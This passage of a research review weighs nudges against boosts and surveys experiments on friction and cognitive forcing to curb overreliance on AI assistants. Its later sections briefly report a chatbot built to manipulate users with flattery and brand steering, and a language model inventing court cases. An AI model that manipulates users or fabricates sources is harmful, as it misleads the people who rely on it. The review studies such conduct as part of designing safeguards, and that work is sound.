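Franklin and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson. In a conference poster, *Nudges Vs Boosts*, Krawiec (2023) reports a similar comparison over two waves. Boosted people made better monetary choices than a control group, but nudged people did not show a similar benefit. The poster's abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so it adds little evidence.

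### Who benefits from a boost

One experiment bears on Herzog and Hertwig's worry that boosts could leave disadvantaged people behind. Caballero and Ploner (2022), in *Boosting or nudging energy consumption?*, recruited 429 people in the UK, half from relatively high-income households and half from low-income ones. Participants heated five rooms in a virtual flat, using a separate slider for each room. They had 24 rounds of 50 seconds each to find, by trial and error, a combination of settings that earned the maximum of 450 points.

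The control group started each round from arbitrary settings. The nudge was a default that started the sliders at a combination worth about 300 points. The boost was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that told people to move one slider until their earnings stopped improving and then go on to the next. These were the average earnings per round:

| Household income | Control | Default | Decision tree |
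|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 374 | 388 | 388 |
| Lower | 356 | 384 | 346 |

In the higher-income group, people did equally well with the default and the tree. In the lower-income group, people did clearly better with the default, and those with the tree earned slightly less than people with no help, mainly in the early rounds. People with lower incomes scored lower on a short test of reasoning and arithmetic, and the difference between the income groups disappeared once Caballero and Ploner took these scores into account, so income itself was probably not the cause.

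They conclude that the boost was harder for people with weaker cognitive skills. This is plausible, but people with low scores did worse in all three conditions, and a statistical test did not clearly show that low scores were a greater handicap with the tree than without it. In Franklin and colleagues' gambles, education and income made no reliable difference to how well the boost worked.

A week later, people who had used the default or the tree did the task again without either, and both groups performed about equally well. Between the last round of the first session and the first round of the second, tree users improved by 14% in the higher-income group and 23% in the lower-income group, compared with 3% and 4% for default users. But the tree users had more room to improve, and the default users showed no sign of getting worse without the default. Starting from a decent combination had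 apparently made it easier for them to explore, so they also learned the task.

This challenges the theory that only boosts teach, but the follow-up is hard to interpret. The second session had no control group, so some of the improvement may just reflect practice. Also, 122 of the 139 people who had used the tree returned, but only 84 of the 144 who had used the default did. If the less successful users of the default stayed away, its effect would look more lasting than it was.

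### Using both

Some researchers test teaching and nudging in combination as well as against each other. In *Sustainable dietary choices improved by reflection before a nudge in an online experiment*, Galizzi, Banerjee and Mourato (2023) compared ways of getting 3,074 people in the UK to choose meals with lower carbon emissions. They tested two nudges (a label and a default that people could opt out of), a boost, a prompt to reflect, and "nudge+", in which people reflect before they see the nudge. Every intervention increased people's intentions to choose sustainable food, but nudge+ worked best. When people made a pledge before seeing a greener default, the emissions from the meals they intended to order fell by 40%.

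The pledge gives people a chance to decide what they want before the default steers them towards it. But the participants ordered no real food, and it is easier to change what people intend to eat than what they eat. The combination can also go wrong. *Immediate backfire?*, an experiment with 611 people in the UK, compared reflection alone with reflection plus a nudge. The nudge backfired after people had pledged to eat sustainably.

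Combining nudges and boosts has also worked outside online surveys. In *Combining nudges and boosts to increase precautionary saving* (2022), researchers added several of each to a large bank's application form for savings accounts, and explained in an electronic message how small risks add up over time. In a randomised trial, these changes raised the number of people opening an account by 25% to 40%, and some of the effects were concentrated among low-income households. Because the trial tested all the changes together, it can't show how much the boosts contributed.

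Hertwig (2017), one of the main advocates of boosting, offers six rules for when to prefer a boost and says he does not aim to show that boosts are better in general. The experiments support that position, since nudges tended to work faster and boosts did well where people had the ability and patience to use them.

### Does nudged behaviour revert?

The best evidence on what happens when a nudge ends comes from home energy reports, letters that American utilities send to households comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The letters reduce electricity use by one or two percent on average over a year. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers found in 2014 that most of the reduction remained two years after the letters stopped.

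Energy may be unusual in this respect. In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) collected studies of nudges that compare people with their peers and calculated how much of each effect remained a year after the nudge ended. On average, 65% of the effect remained for saving energy and water, but only 4% for charitable giving, financial saving, voting and complying with rules such as tax laws. Some of these figures are extrapolated from shorter follow-ups, but the difference is too large for extrapolation alone to explain.

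To find out why energy is different, Brandon and colleagues studied 139,908 homes whose first resident had moved out, using data from 38 randomised experiments with home energy reports. The reports stopped when that resident left, but the utility kept recording the home's electricity use. The next resident had never been part of the experiment, so if homes that had once received reports still used less electricity than homes that had not, the reason was probably something in the building, such as efficient light bulbs or draught-proofing on the doors.

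The homes used 2.1% less electricity than the control homes before the move and 1.1% less after it. About half of the saving (1.11/2.14, or 52%) therefore stayed with the house, though the data are consistent with anything from roughly a quarter to three quarters.

Differences between types of home support this explanation. In rented homes, where tenants have little reason to invest in the building, the saving disappeared when the tenant left. Much more of it remained in homes with electric heating, where draught-proofing cuts the electricity bill. The method assumes that homes that had received letters did not attract thriftier buyers. Brandon and colleagues think this unlikely, because buyers rarely see a home's energy bills, but they could not check how much electricity the new residents had used in their previous homes.

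They attribute the other half of the saving to habits. They calculated that half by subtracting the part that stayed with the house from the full saving, which they measured while the letters were still arriving. It may therefore include things people did only because another letter was due. Allcott and Rogers's finding suggests that some of it lasts, since their households stayed in the same homes and kept saving.

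These results show that a nudge can have lasting effects without teaching anything. A person who buys an efficient bulb because of a letter saves electricity for years, even if they forget the letter and learn nothing about energy. Yet Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's withdrawal test would probably class the letter as a boost because its effect lasts. Only a separate measure of competence can distinguish a skill from a habit or a change in the surroundings.

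Nudged behaviour therefore reverts after some nudges but not others. Effects fade quickly when people have to make the effort again each time, as with voting or giving to charity. They last when a single action has continuing benefits or when, as with pension defaults, people don't have to do anything.

### How large are nudge effects on average?

It would help to know how well nudges work before asking whether their effects last longer than those of boosts. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is close to medium by the usual convention. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and put the average at 0.04, which is close to zero.

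The two teams disagreed about how far to correct for publication bias. Studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in journals than studies that find none, so an average of published results tends to be too high. If 20 teams each run a small trial of a useless nudge, one will probably get a significant result by luck, and if only that team publishes, the nudge will look effective.

Researchers can look for signs of missing trials by comparing small published trials with large ones. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, so if the small trials report much bigger effects than the large ones, some unsuccessful small trials have probably gone unpublished. Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of publication bias but still considered nudges effective overall. Maier and colleagues corrected for it more heavily, and pointed out that effects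 varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average is near zero.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the problem by using the records of two organisations that run nudge trials for American government agencies. The records covered 126 trials with about 23 million people, including unpublished trials. The nudges raised the share of people doing what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

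Their figure is probably the best guide to what a typical letter or reminder achieves at scale. It is a weaker guide to defaults, which few of the government trials used. An average over all nudges has limited meaning because it combines changes that work through inertia with messages that people have to read and act on.

According to Brandon and colleagues, DellaVigna and Linos also found that effects were about 0.7% smaller for each extra day over which a trial measured its outcome. At that rate, the average effect would disappear within another year or two, but the estimate is so uncertain that there may be no decline.

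Boosts have not been tested as thoroughly as nudges. When the dormitory trial appeared, its researchers knew of no reviews of boosts in energy saving comparable to those of nudges. Some trials of boosts alone have longer follow-ups, but they do not show how boosts compare with nudges. Publication bias tends to be worst in small studies of new ideas, and most of the direct comparisons are small. Comparing the corrected average for nudges with uncorrected results for boosts would therefore be unfair.

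### From electricity bills to AI assistants

Franklin and colleagues' experiment with gambles comes closest to the choice facing a designer of assistants. Their disclosure nudge showed people the expected values for every choice, as an assistant would, while their boost taught people to calculate the values themselves. The boosted group did better on gains, even though only the nudged group had help while choosing. The researchers never took the expected values away from the nudged group, so they could not tell what those people had learned from seeing them.

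In most of the other studies, the researchers knew which way they wanted people's behavior to change. Nurses should always clean their hands when the protocol says so, and students can nearly always use less electricity. But how much a user should rely on an assistant varies from one answer to the next, so a constant nudge towards caution could replace overreliance with underreliance. A developer who knew which answers were wrong could correct them instead of adding a nudge, so in practice a targeted nudge would have to depend on an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong, and it would be only as good as that estimate. Teaching users to judge answers could in principle reduce both overreliance and underreliance, though none of these experiments tested that skill.

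A city must keep paying to send letters, but a developer can leave a nudge in an assistant permanently at almost no cost. Users may stop noticing it, though, as the nudged students may have done after week 8. A setting that always asks for the user's own estimate first would be more like the light bulb, because it would keep working after the user forgot choosing it. Only a skill would help once the assistant was unavailable, and the hospital study's one-week follow-up is too short to show whether a skill would last until then.

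Finally, the researchers had more power over their participants than a developer has over users. Franklin and colleagues could require people to solve three practice problems before continuing, and the Swedish students received a €25 voucher. Even so, the students missed any tip they did not scan in time, and participants in the virtual flat hardly ever looked at the decision tree again after the instructions. They also spent 28 seconds on each round, compared with 21 for people with the default. Most people open an assistant to save time, and they can switch to another one if it requires a lesson.

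## Does slowing users down make them think for themselves?

Slowing users down requires less of them than teaching them does. In experiments, it has helped people catch some of an assistant's mistakes, but few researchers have then removed the assistant to test whether people's own judgment had improved.

### Why people skip checking

Checking an answer takes far more time and effort than accepting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people tend to accept a model's output when a task demands more time and attention than they can spare. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have exposed the error, but nothing about the citations marked them as false.

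In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat users as weighing the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and each correct answer earns the user 50 cents. A user who accepts everything earns 40 cents per question on average, and one who catches and corrects every mistake earns 50. Checking is therefore worth at most 10 cents per question, and a user will skip it if that doesn't seem worth the effort. If a correct answer earns only one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and we would expect hardly anyone to bother. On this account, designers can reduce overreliance by making checking easier, or by adding friction that makes it harder to skip.

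In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) think people form a general impression of how competent an assistant is and then follow it, without considering each answer separately. If so, a brief interruption might be enough to start them thinking. But if users instead weigh whether checking is worth the effort, they may sit through a 30-second wait and then accept the answer, because the wait doesn't make checking any easier.

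### Forms of cognitive forcing

Most designs follow one of these sequences:

- Answer first: the user commits to an answer, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer.
- Wait: the user sees the problem at once, but the advice appears only after a fixed delay.
- Request: the advice stays hidden until the user clicks to see it.
- Question: the user sees the advice, but must say what it assumes or why it might be wrong before accepting it.
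- Reveal in parts: the user sees part of an answer or explanation and works out what comes next before seeing more.

Asking users to answer before they see the advice does the most to reduce the effort they save by deferring. They have already done much of the work when the advice appears, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. A delay reduces the time saved by deferring, but users may spend the wait looking at their phones. Having to press a button adds one click. Questions directly prompt users to check the advice, though they can type anything to get past them.

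Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe two ways of revealing an answer in parts. Partial explanations leave gaps in the AI's reasoning for the user to fill, and earlier researchers found that these explanations reduced overreliance. In "Lead and Reveal", beginning programmers reason through the structure of a program step by step before they see the finished code. This technique was the most effective of several that Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared, but it also supports learners as they work, so it may work partly by teaching.

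### From diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where research suggested that wrong diagnoses often result from biased reasoning or from putting information together badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Medical educators responded with courses and simulations that taught doctors about common reasoning errors. Others introduced forcing functions, which apply while the doctor is deciding. These include checklists, requests to rule out an alternative explicitly, and diagnostic time-outs, in which the doctor pauses to reconsider a diagnosis before settling on it. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnoses more than education did. This is evidence against teaching general lessons about bias, but weaker evidence against teaching a specific procedure, such as drawing a frequency tree.

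Buçinca and colleagues then tested forcing functions on AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the highest in carbohydrates.

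Some people worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design also warned them when the AI was unsure. Three other designs slowed people down. In one, people answered first and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds, during which they saw a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. Each person used two designs, one after the other.

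The table shows how often people chose correctly, with results for the three friction designs combined. People without AI answered the same questions but saw no advice.

| | No AI | AI, no friction | AI with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Complete replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
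| Complete replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time without friction and 48% of the time with it. For the complete replacement, the figures were 30% and 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with friction, people did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

Friction also did little to raise overall accuracy. Since the advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the overall score for choosing which ingredient to remove by almost five points, but it rose by only one. People must have lost about five points on the questions where the advice was right, presumably because they sometimes rejected it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that the friction reduced reliance on correct advice.

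The three friction designs did not differ significantly from one another. This could mean any interruption is enough, as the habit account suggests. But only a fraction of the participants tried each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between answering first and clicking a button.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people like a design less the more it reduces overreliance, but the evidence is mixed. On five-point scales, people rated the friction designs as more complex than the ordinary AI designs (2.95 against 2.64). Their trust in the AI (3.72 against 3.91) and their wish to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly but not significantly lower. The conclusion rests mainly on the finding that people who trusted or liked a design more did worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective friction annoys people,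 or that trusting people check less whatever the design.

Friction helped people with a high need for cognition more, at least on the harder part of the task. When the AI was wrong, friction raised their success at the complete replacement from 2% to 11%. Among people with a low need for cognition, success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing which ingredient to remove.

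All these results concern how people judged meals with the assistant's help. Buçinca and colleagues did not examine whether people who had answered first, or waited, became better at judging meals alone.

### Making checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance without forcing users to slow down, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation: the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line.

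The drawn route did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and people also chose the right exit more often. Following a line through a large maze is much quicker than searching for the way out. When the researchers wrote the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), overreliance was no lower than with no explanation, probably because following the list was nearly as tedious as solving the maze.

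This may be why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. If an assistant answers a question about a passage and adds a paragraph of reasoning, checking the reasoning can take as long as reading the passage. An explanation helps only when it makes checking considerably easier than doing the task. It is hard to predict how much easier checking must be, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the drawn route to help in medium mazes too, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes were not difficult enough.

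In the third experiment, they made the mistakes easier to see. One group saw the route stop at the wall, and another saw it turn blue after passing through the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version followed the AI when it was wrong. In the fourth, participants did some mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, and the same participants overrelied less at the higher rate. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply form an opinion of an assistant and stick to it. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

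These explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers made sure that every mistake was visible. A language model that gets an answer wrong can also write a fluent argument for it, without any error as obvious as a line through a wall. And software that could recognise where to turn the line blue could have chosen a different exit instead. The results apply best to work that is hard to do but easy to check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. They also cover only people's judgment while using the tool, and spotting a line that crosses a wall is unlikely to make anyone better at mazes.

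Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed results more generally. Among the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### Questions about AI-written plans

People now often ask assistants for work that is longer and harder to check than an exit from a maze. Many assistants therefore write a plan before producing a document, so users can correct misunderstandings early. But users may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible document. Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment with 214 people in the UK and the US to test whether questions about the plan would help.

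Participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes and a news summary. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in advance. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps), and the drafts contained the same errors. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, did their group's exercise, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers used the feedback to judge whether participants had noticed the errors.

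There were four groups:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it. They could choose from a list or write their own answer.
- The what-if group (50 people) picked the step they considered most critical and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The combined group (59 people) did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.
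- The control group (60 people) clicked a button to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. This is some evidence that asking about assumptions leads to less overreliance than asking what-if questions, but not that it leads to less than asking nothing. Doing both exercises had no clear benefit either. Underreliance, or finding fault with sound work, was also lowest in the assumptions group, but none of the differences in underreliance was significant.

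Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easier to examine because each step already contains them, whereas a what-if question requires people to imagine a change and trace its consequences through the plan. Another possible reason is that the assumptions exercise gave people more information. GPT-4o wrote the exercise's answer options for each step, while the what-if questions came from a general template. Reading a list of possible assumptions might help someone notice an error even if they do little reasoning of their own.

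The researchers treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had reconsidered how far to trust the work. The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the control and what-if groups, but the differences were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between individuals and tasks. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they felt the experience had made them think critically. People rated the combined exercise as more helpful than either exercise alone, but it did not reduce overreliance further.

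The main analysis and the appendix also contradict each other. In the main analysis, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the combined, control and what-if groups. A statistical model in the appendix gives the opposite order, with an adjusted accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group and 58% for the what-if group. The model also reverses the main finding about the tasks, showing higher accuracy on the plans that contained errors. Adjusting for personality and experience is unlikely to reverse every comparison. The most likely explanation is that the model counted wrong answers as right ones, but until the researchers resolve the discrepancy, the advantage of the assumptions exercise is uncertain.

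In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people work with the questions. The questions led participants who had concentrated on the draft back to material they needed for checking, namely the plan and often the source documents, which some had barely looked at. The experiment measured how well people reviewed the AI's work, not whether they could plan or write a document better without it.

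### Thinking before asking

Designers can also apply the answer-first rule to a whole piece of work by withholding the assistant until the user has started. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a claim about health, for example that urine can worsen a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the beginning, while the others had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

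People who had to start alone produced more ideas, and their ideas were less similar to the model's. They also felt more confident in their creativity and took more credit for the result. Some of the difference in similarity follows from the procedure, because people can't copy a suggestion they haven't seen yet. Those who started alone also spent longer on the task, about 12 minutes on average, versus under 10. They therefore did more original work with the tool, but these results don't show whether they would have more ideas without it next time.

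Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, ran a larger experiment with 393 people and also varied how much time they had. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o during the first third of that time, during the last third, throughout, or not at all.

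Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, people summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory. These were the average scores:

| Access to the chatbot | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
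|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Given 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end, who had only about three minutes to use it. Given 30 minutes, those who started without it scored higher. This reversal between short and long tasks was statistically significant, but no difference between individual groups' essays was significant in the 30-minute condition.

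With 30 minutes, both groups had the chatbot for 10 minutes, at the start for people with early access and at the end for those with late access. Both groups' essays contained more arguments that the chatbot had not supplied when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, but the average increase was only 0.28 with early access, compared with 1.80 with late access. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers limited what people later considered, even after they lost access to it.

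When they had 30 minutes, people who consulted the chatbot at the end made about as many valid arguments as people without access, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer, then added arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also given. An assistant may help people more by showing them what their opinion overlooks than by giving them an opinion.

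The recall scores come closer to measuring how people work without the tool. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than those who never had it, and those with late access fell in between. But remembering the documents in one case doesn't show that someone can reason better about the next. People also seemed largely unaware of the effects of timing. Their ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so users who choose when to consult an assistant may get little warning that they are doing it too early.

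In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) present a writing tool that leaves the AI available and, intended as a warning, shows users how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. Only four people tested it, so the study shows at most that such feedback can make writers more aware of what they have borrowed.

An earlier maths experiment by Harsh Kumar and colleagues, summarised by Zhi and colleagues, provides better evidence on later work. Students practised problems with explanations from a language model, and those who attempted each problem before seeing the explanation did better on a test. The experiment combined friction with teaching, because the explanations showed students how to solve the problems they had just tried.

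*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) covers people who could use an assistant as they liked. Those who thought aloud in their messages tended to do better on similar tasks later without it, and those who asked directly for answers tended to do worse. As with the hint-seekers in the fractions experiment, this may only reflect existing differences between the people who chose each approach. An assistant could require all users to explain their thinking before it replies, but it would take a randomised trial to show whether this helps people who wouldn't do it by choice.

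## When does friction backfire?

Friction takes users' time and effort, so it is worth adding only if it improves their judgment or work enough to justify that. In several experiments it did not. Some people sat through it and followed the AI anyway. Others lost track of their task, produced worse work or rejected good advice along with bad.

### When it makes no difference

Shrika Vejandla and colleagues ran an experiment on psychiatric decisions in which 373 people judged the risk of violence with help from an AI (summarised in Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Watchdog*). Three forms of cognitive forcing all failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

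A likely reason is that a pause helps only if the user can notice the mistake. If an AI overrates the danger posed by patients from one ethnic group, the pattern shows up across hundreds of cases, but a single biased recommendation looks like any other, and thinking about it for longer may not reveal the bias.

Changing the form of the advice may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without AI. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm instead flagged something about the case without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flag added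 no delay, but it gives less help to someone who needs a recommendation.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about replies that flatter them, favour a brand or otherwise steer them. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot designed to use such tactics. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures.

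The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, too few to show that the written response weakened the warning, but it gives no reason to think the extra work helped. Forcing also did not significantly reduce compliance when the tool briefed people about manipulation in advance.

Cognitive forcing can still work despite these results. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few methods that have improved how people rely on AI. It probably works best when users have enough information to find the AI's mistake once they start looking.

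### When it takes attention from the task

Friction is meant to direct effort towards the task, but users may spend that effort on the friction itself. Chen and Gero asked 24 people to each write eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of six friction designs. The table shows how each condition compared with the ordinary chatbot. Workload combines ratings of effort, frustration and similar demands. Ownership is on a five-point scale, and recall is the share of their own paragraph that people later remembered, from 0 to 1.

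| Condition | Workload | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt needs 20 words, and the reply is at most half as long as the prompt | +5.7 | +1.9 | +0.23 |
| Reply disappears after 15 seconds | +5.7 | +1.2 | +0.29 |
| Chatbot replies only with questions | +5.6 | +2.3 | +0.40 |
| One sentence per reply | +4.6 | +1.4 | +0.21 |
| Reply visible only while holding four keys | +4.6 | +1.0 | +0.23 |
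| User drafts an answer first | +2.1 | +1.0 | +0.07 |
| No chatbot | +3.4 | +2.7 | +0.50 |

All six friction designs significantly increased workload. They also increased people's sense of ownership, and all but the one that asked for a draft significantly improved people's memory of what they had written. However, people felt the most ownership and remembered the most when they wrote without a chatbot, which they also found less taxing than five of the six designs. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot, four and a half alone, and between five and six and a half with friction.

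For a paragraph of 50 to 80 words, people who wanted to stay involved would have done better to write without the chatbot. Chen and Gero did not assess how good the paragraphs were, so the chatbot may still have improved them. Someone who lacks the information they need also can't simply write alone.

Participants disliked losing text they were still reading. With the timer, they had to move a slider every 15 seconds to bring the reply back. One participant called this "a waste of time", and another said its only use would be to frustrate people. A third was too busy with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" to develop any ideas. Holding down four keys took both hands, so one person could not scroll properly.

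Participants disagreed about other designs. One said that the minimum prompt length had made them think a lot, while another objected to writing 100 words to get 50 back. The chatbot that only asked questions helped a person who wanted directions to explore, but annoyed someone who had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting facts. A fixed design can therefore help at one stage of a task and get in the way at the next.

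Some people also satisfied the rules without doing the thinking. To reach the minimum length, one padded prompts with repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies, even though the software checked for repetition.

Friction doesn't have to be this tiring. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between people who answered questions about an AI's plan and people who clicked straight through. Questions about material that people have to read anyway may be less tiring than controls over whether they can see it. Timing may matter too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people ignored security messages more often when the messages interrupted another task than when they arrived at a quieter moment.

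### When it makes the work worse

An assistant that asks questions may keep users thinking but leave them with a poorer result. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2027), in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, asked 20 graduate students in computing to invent maths problems, some based on a party where nine friends all shake hands, and revise them with help from GPT-4o. In one session, the model offered two alternative versions of each of the student's problems. In the other, it used the Socratic method, asking two guiding questions without suggesting any wording.

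A rater who did not know which kind of help the student had received scored the problems from 0 to 8 for accuracy, clarity, difficulty and novelty. The average score rose by 1.95 points with direct suggestions (from 2.13 to 4.08) and by 0.72 points with questions (from 2.00 to 2.72). Fourteen of the 20 students improved their problems more with suggestions, and five improved them more with questions. Revising also took about twice as long with questions.

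Part of the higher score reflects GPT-4o's work, because students could copy its versions. The advantage was most evident in clarity and novelty, which a ready-made version can supply. The students never revised a problem without help, so it is also unclear whether the questions helped more than revising alone would have.

Sharmin and colleagues also did not test the students later without the model. One student said the questions "made me think more", and this may have taught them something about writing problems. A teacher who needs a good problem for tomorrow's lesson should probably take the suggestions. The experiment doesn't show whether questions or suggestions are better for a student learning to write problems.

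Withholding information can also make it harder to catch mistakes. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar, all with AI suggestions that came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People overrelied on the AI less with partial explanations than with none, and least with full ones. Partial explanations may have prompted some thought, but they left out details that people could have used to check the answer. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people caught more errors when checking became easier.

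### When people reject good advice

Some friction makes people warier of all advice without making them better at judging it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice came in one of four forms: plain, with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

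The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any shift in an estimate towards the advice counts as following it.

| Form of advice | Logic: followed better advice | Logic: rejected advice that was no better | Jars: followed better advice | Jars: rejected advice that was no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
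| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Leaving out the answer reduced overreliance in both tasks. With the jars, it also cut the use of helpful advice from 91% to 67%. People had to do the last step of the calculation to learn what the advice was, and many apparently didn't bother. On the logic questions, the use of helpful advice fell from 66% to 58%, which could be due to chance.

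The reminder was the only version that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and only on the logic questions. It also took people the least extra time, which is some evidence against the idea that more effort leads to better judgment.

None of the changes significantly affected how many logic questions people answered correctly. Across all groups, people got 46% right after seeing the advice, but would have got 62% if they had always picked the better of their own answer and the AI's. On these questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one, so they may not have noticed when friction led them to a wrong decision.

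*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) calls these results the most direct evidence that friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. This description fits leaving out the answer, but it fits the reminder less well. The experiment also measures only the effect of adding more friction, because everyone answered first.

Requiring users to answer before they see the AI's advice can also backfire. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared participants in a radiology task who saw an AI's reading from the start with others who had to record a provisional reading first. Those who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They may have become attached to their first answer, in which case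 the friction reduced the AI's influence on them but also made them harder to correct.

### A break-even calculation

Whether friction raises accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. Let p be the probability that its advice is right. Suppose that friction raises users' rejection of wrong advice by x, and that they then find the right answer with probability q. Suppose that it also raises their rejection of right advice by y, and that they then reach the right answer anyway with probability r. The net change in accuracy is:

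change = (1 − p)xq − py(1 − r)

The part before the minus sign is the wrong advice that users correct because of friction, and the part after it is the right advice that they replace with a mistake.

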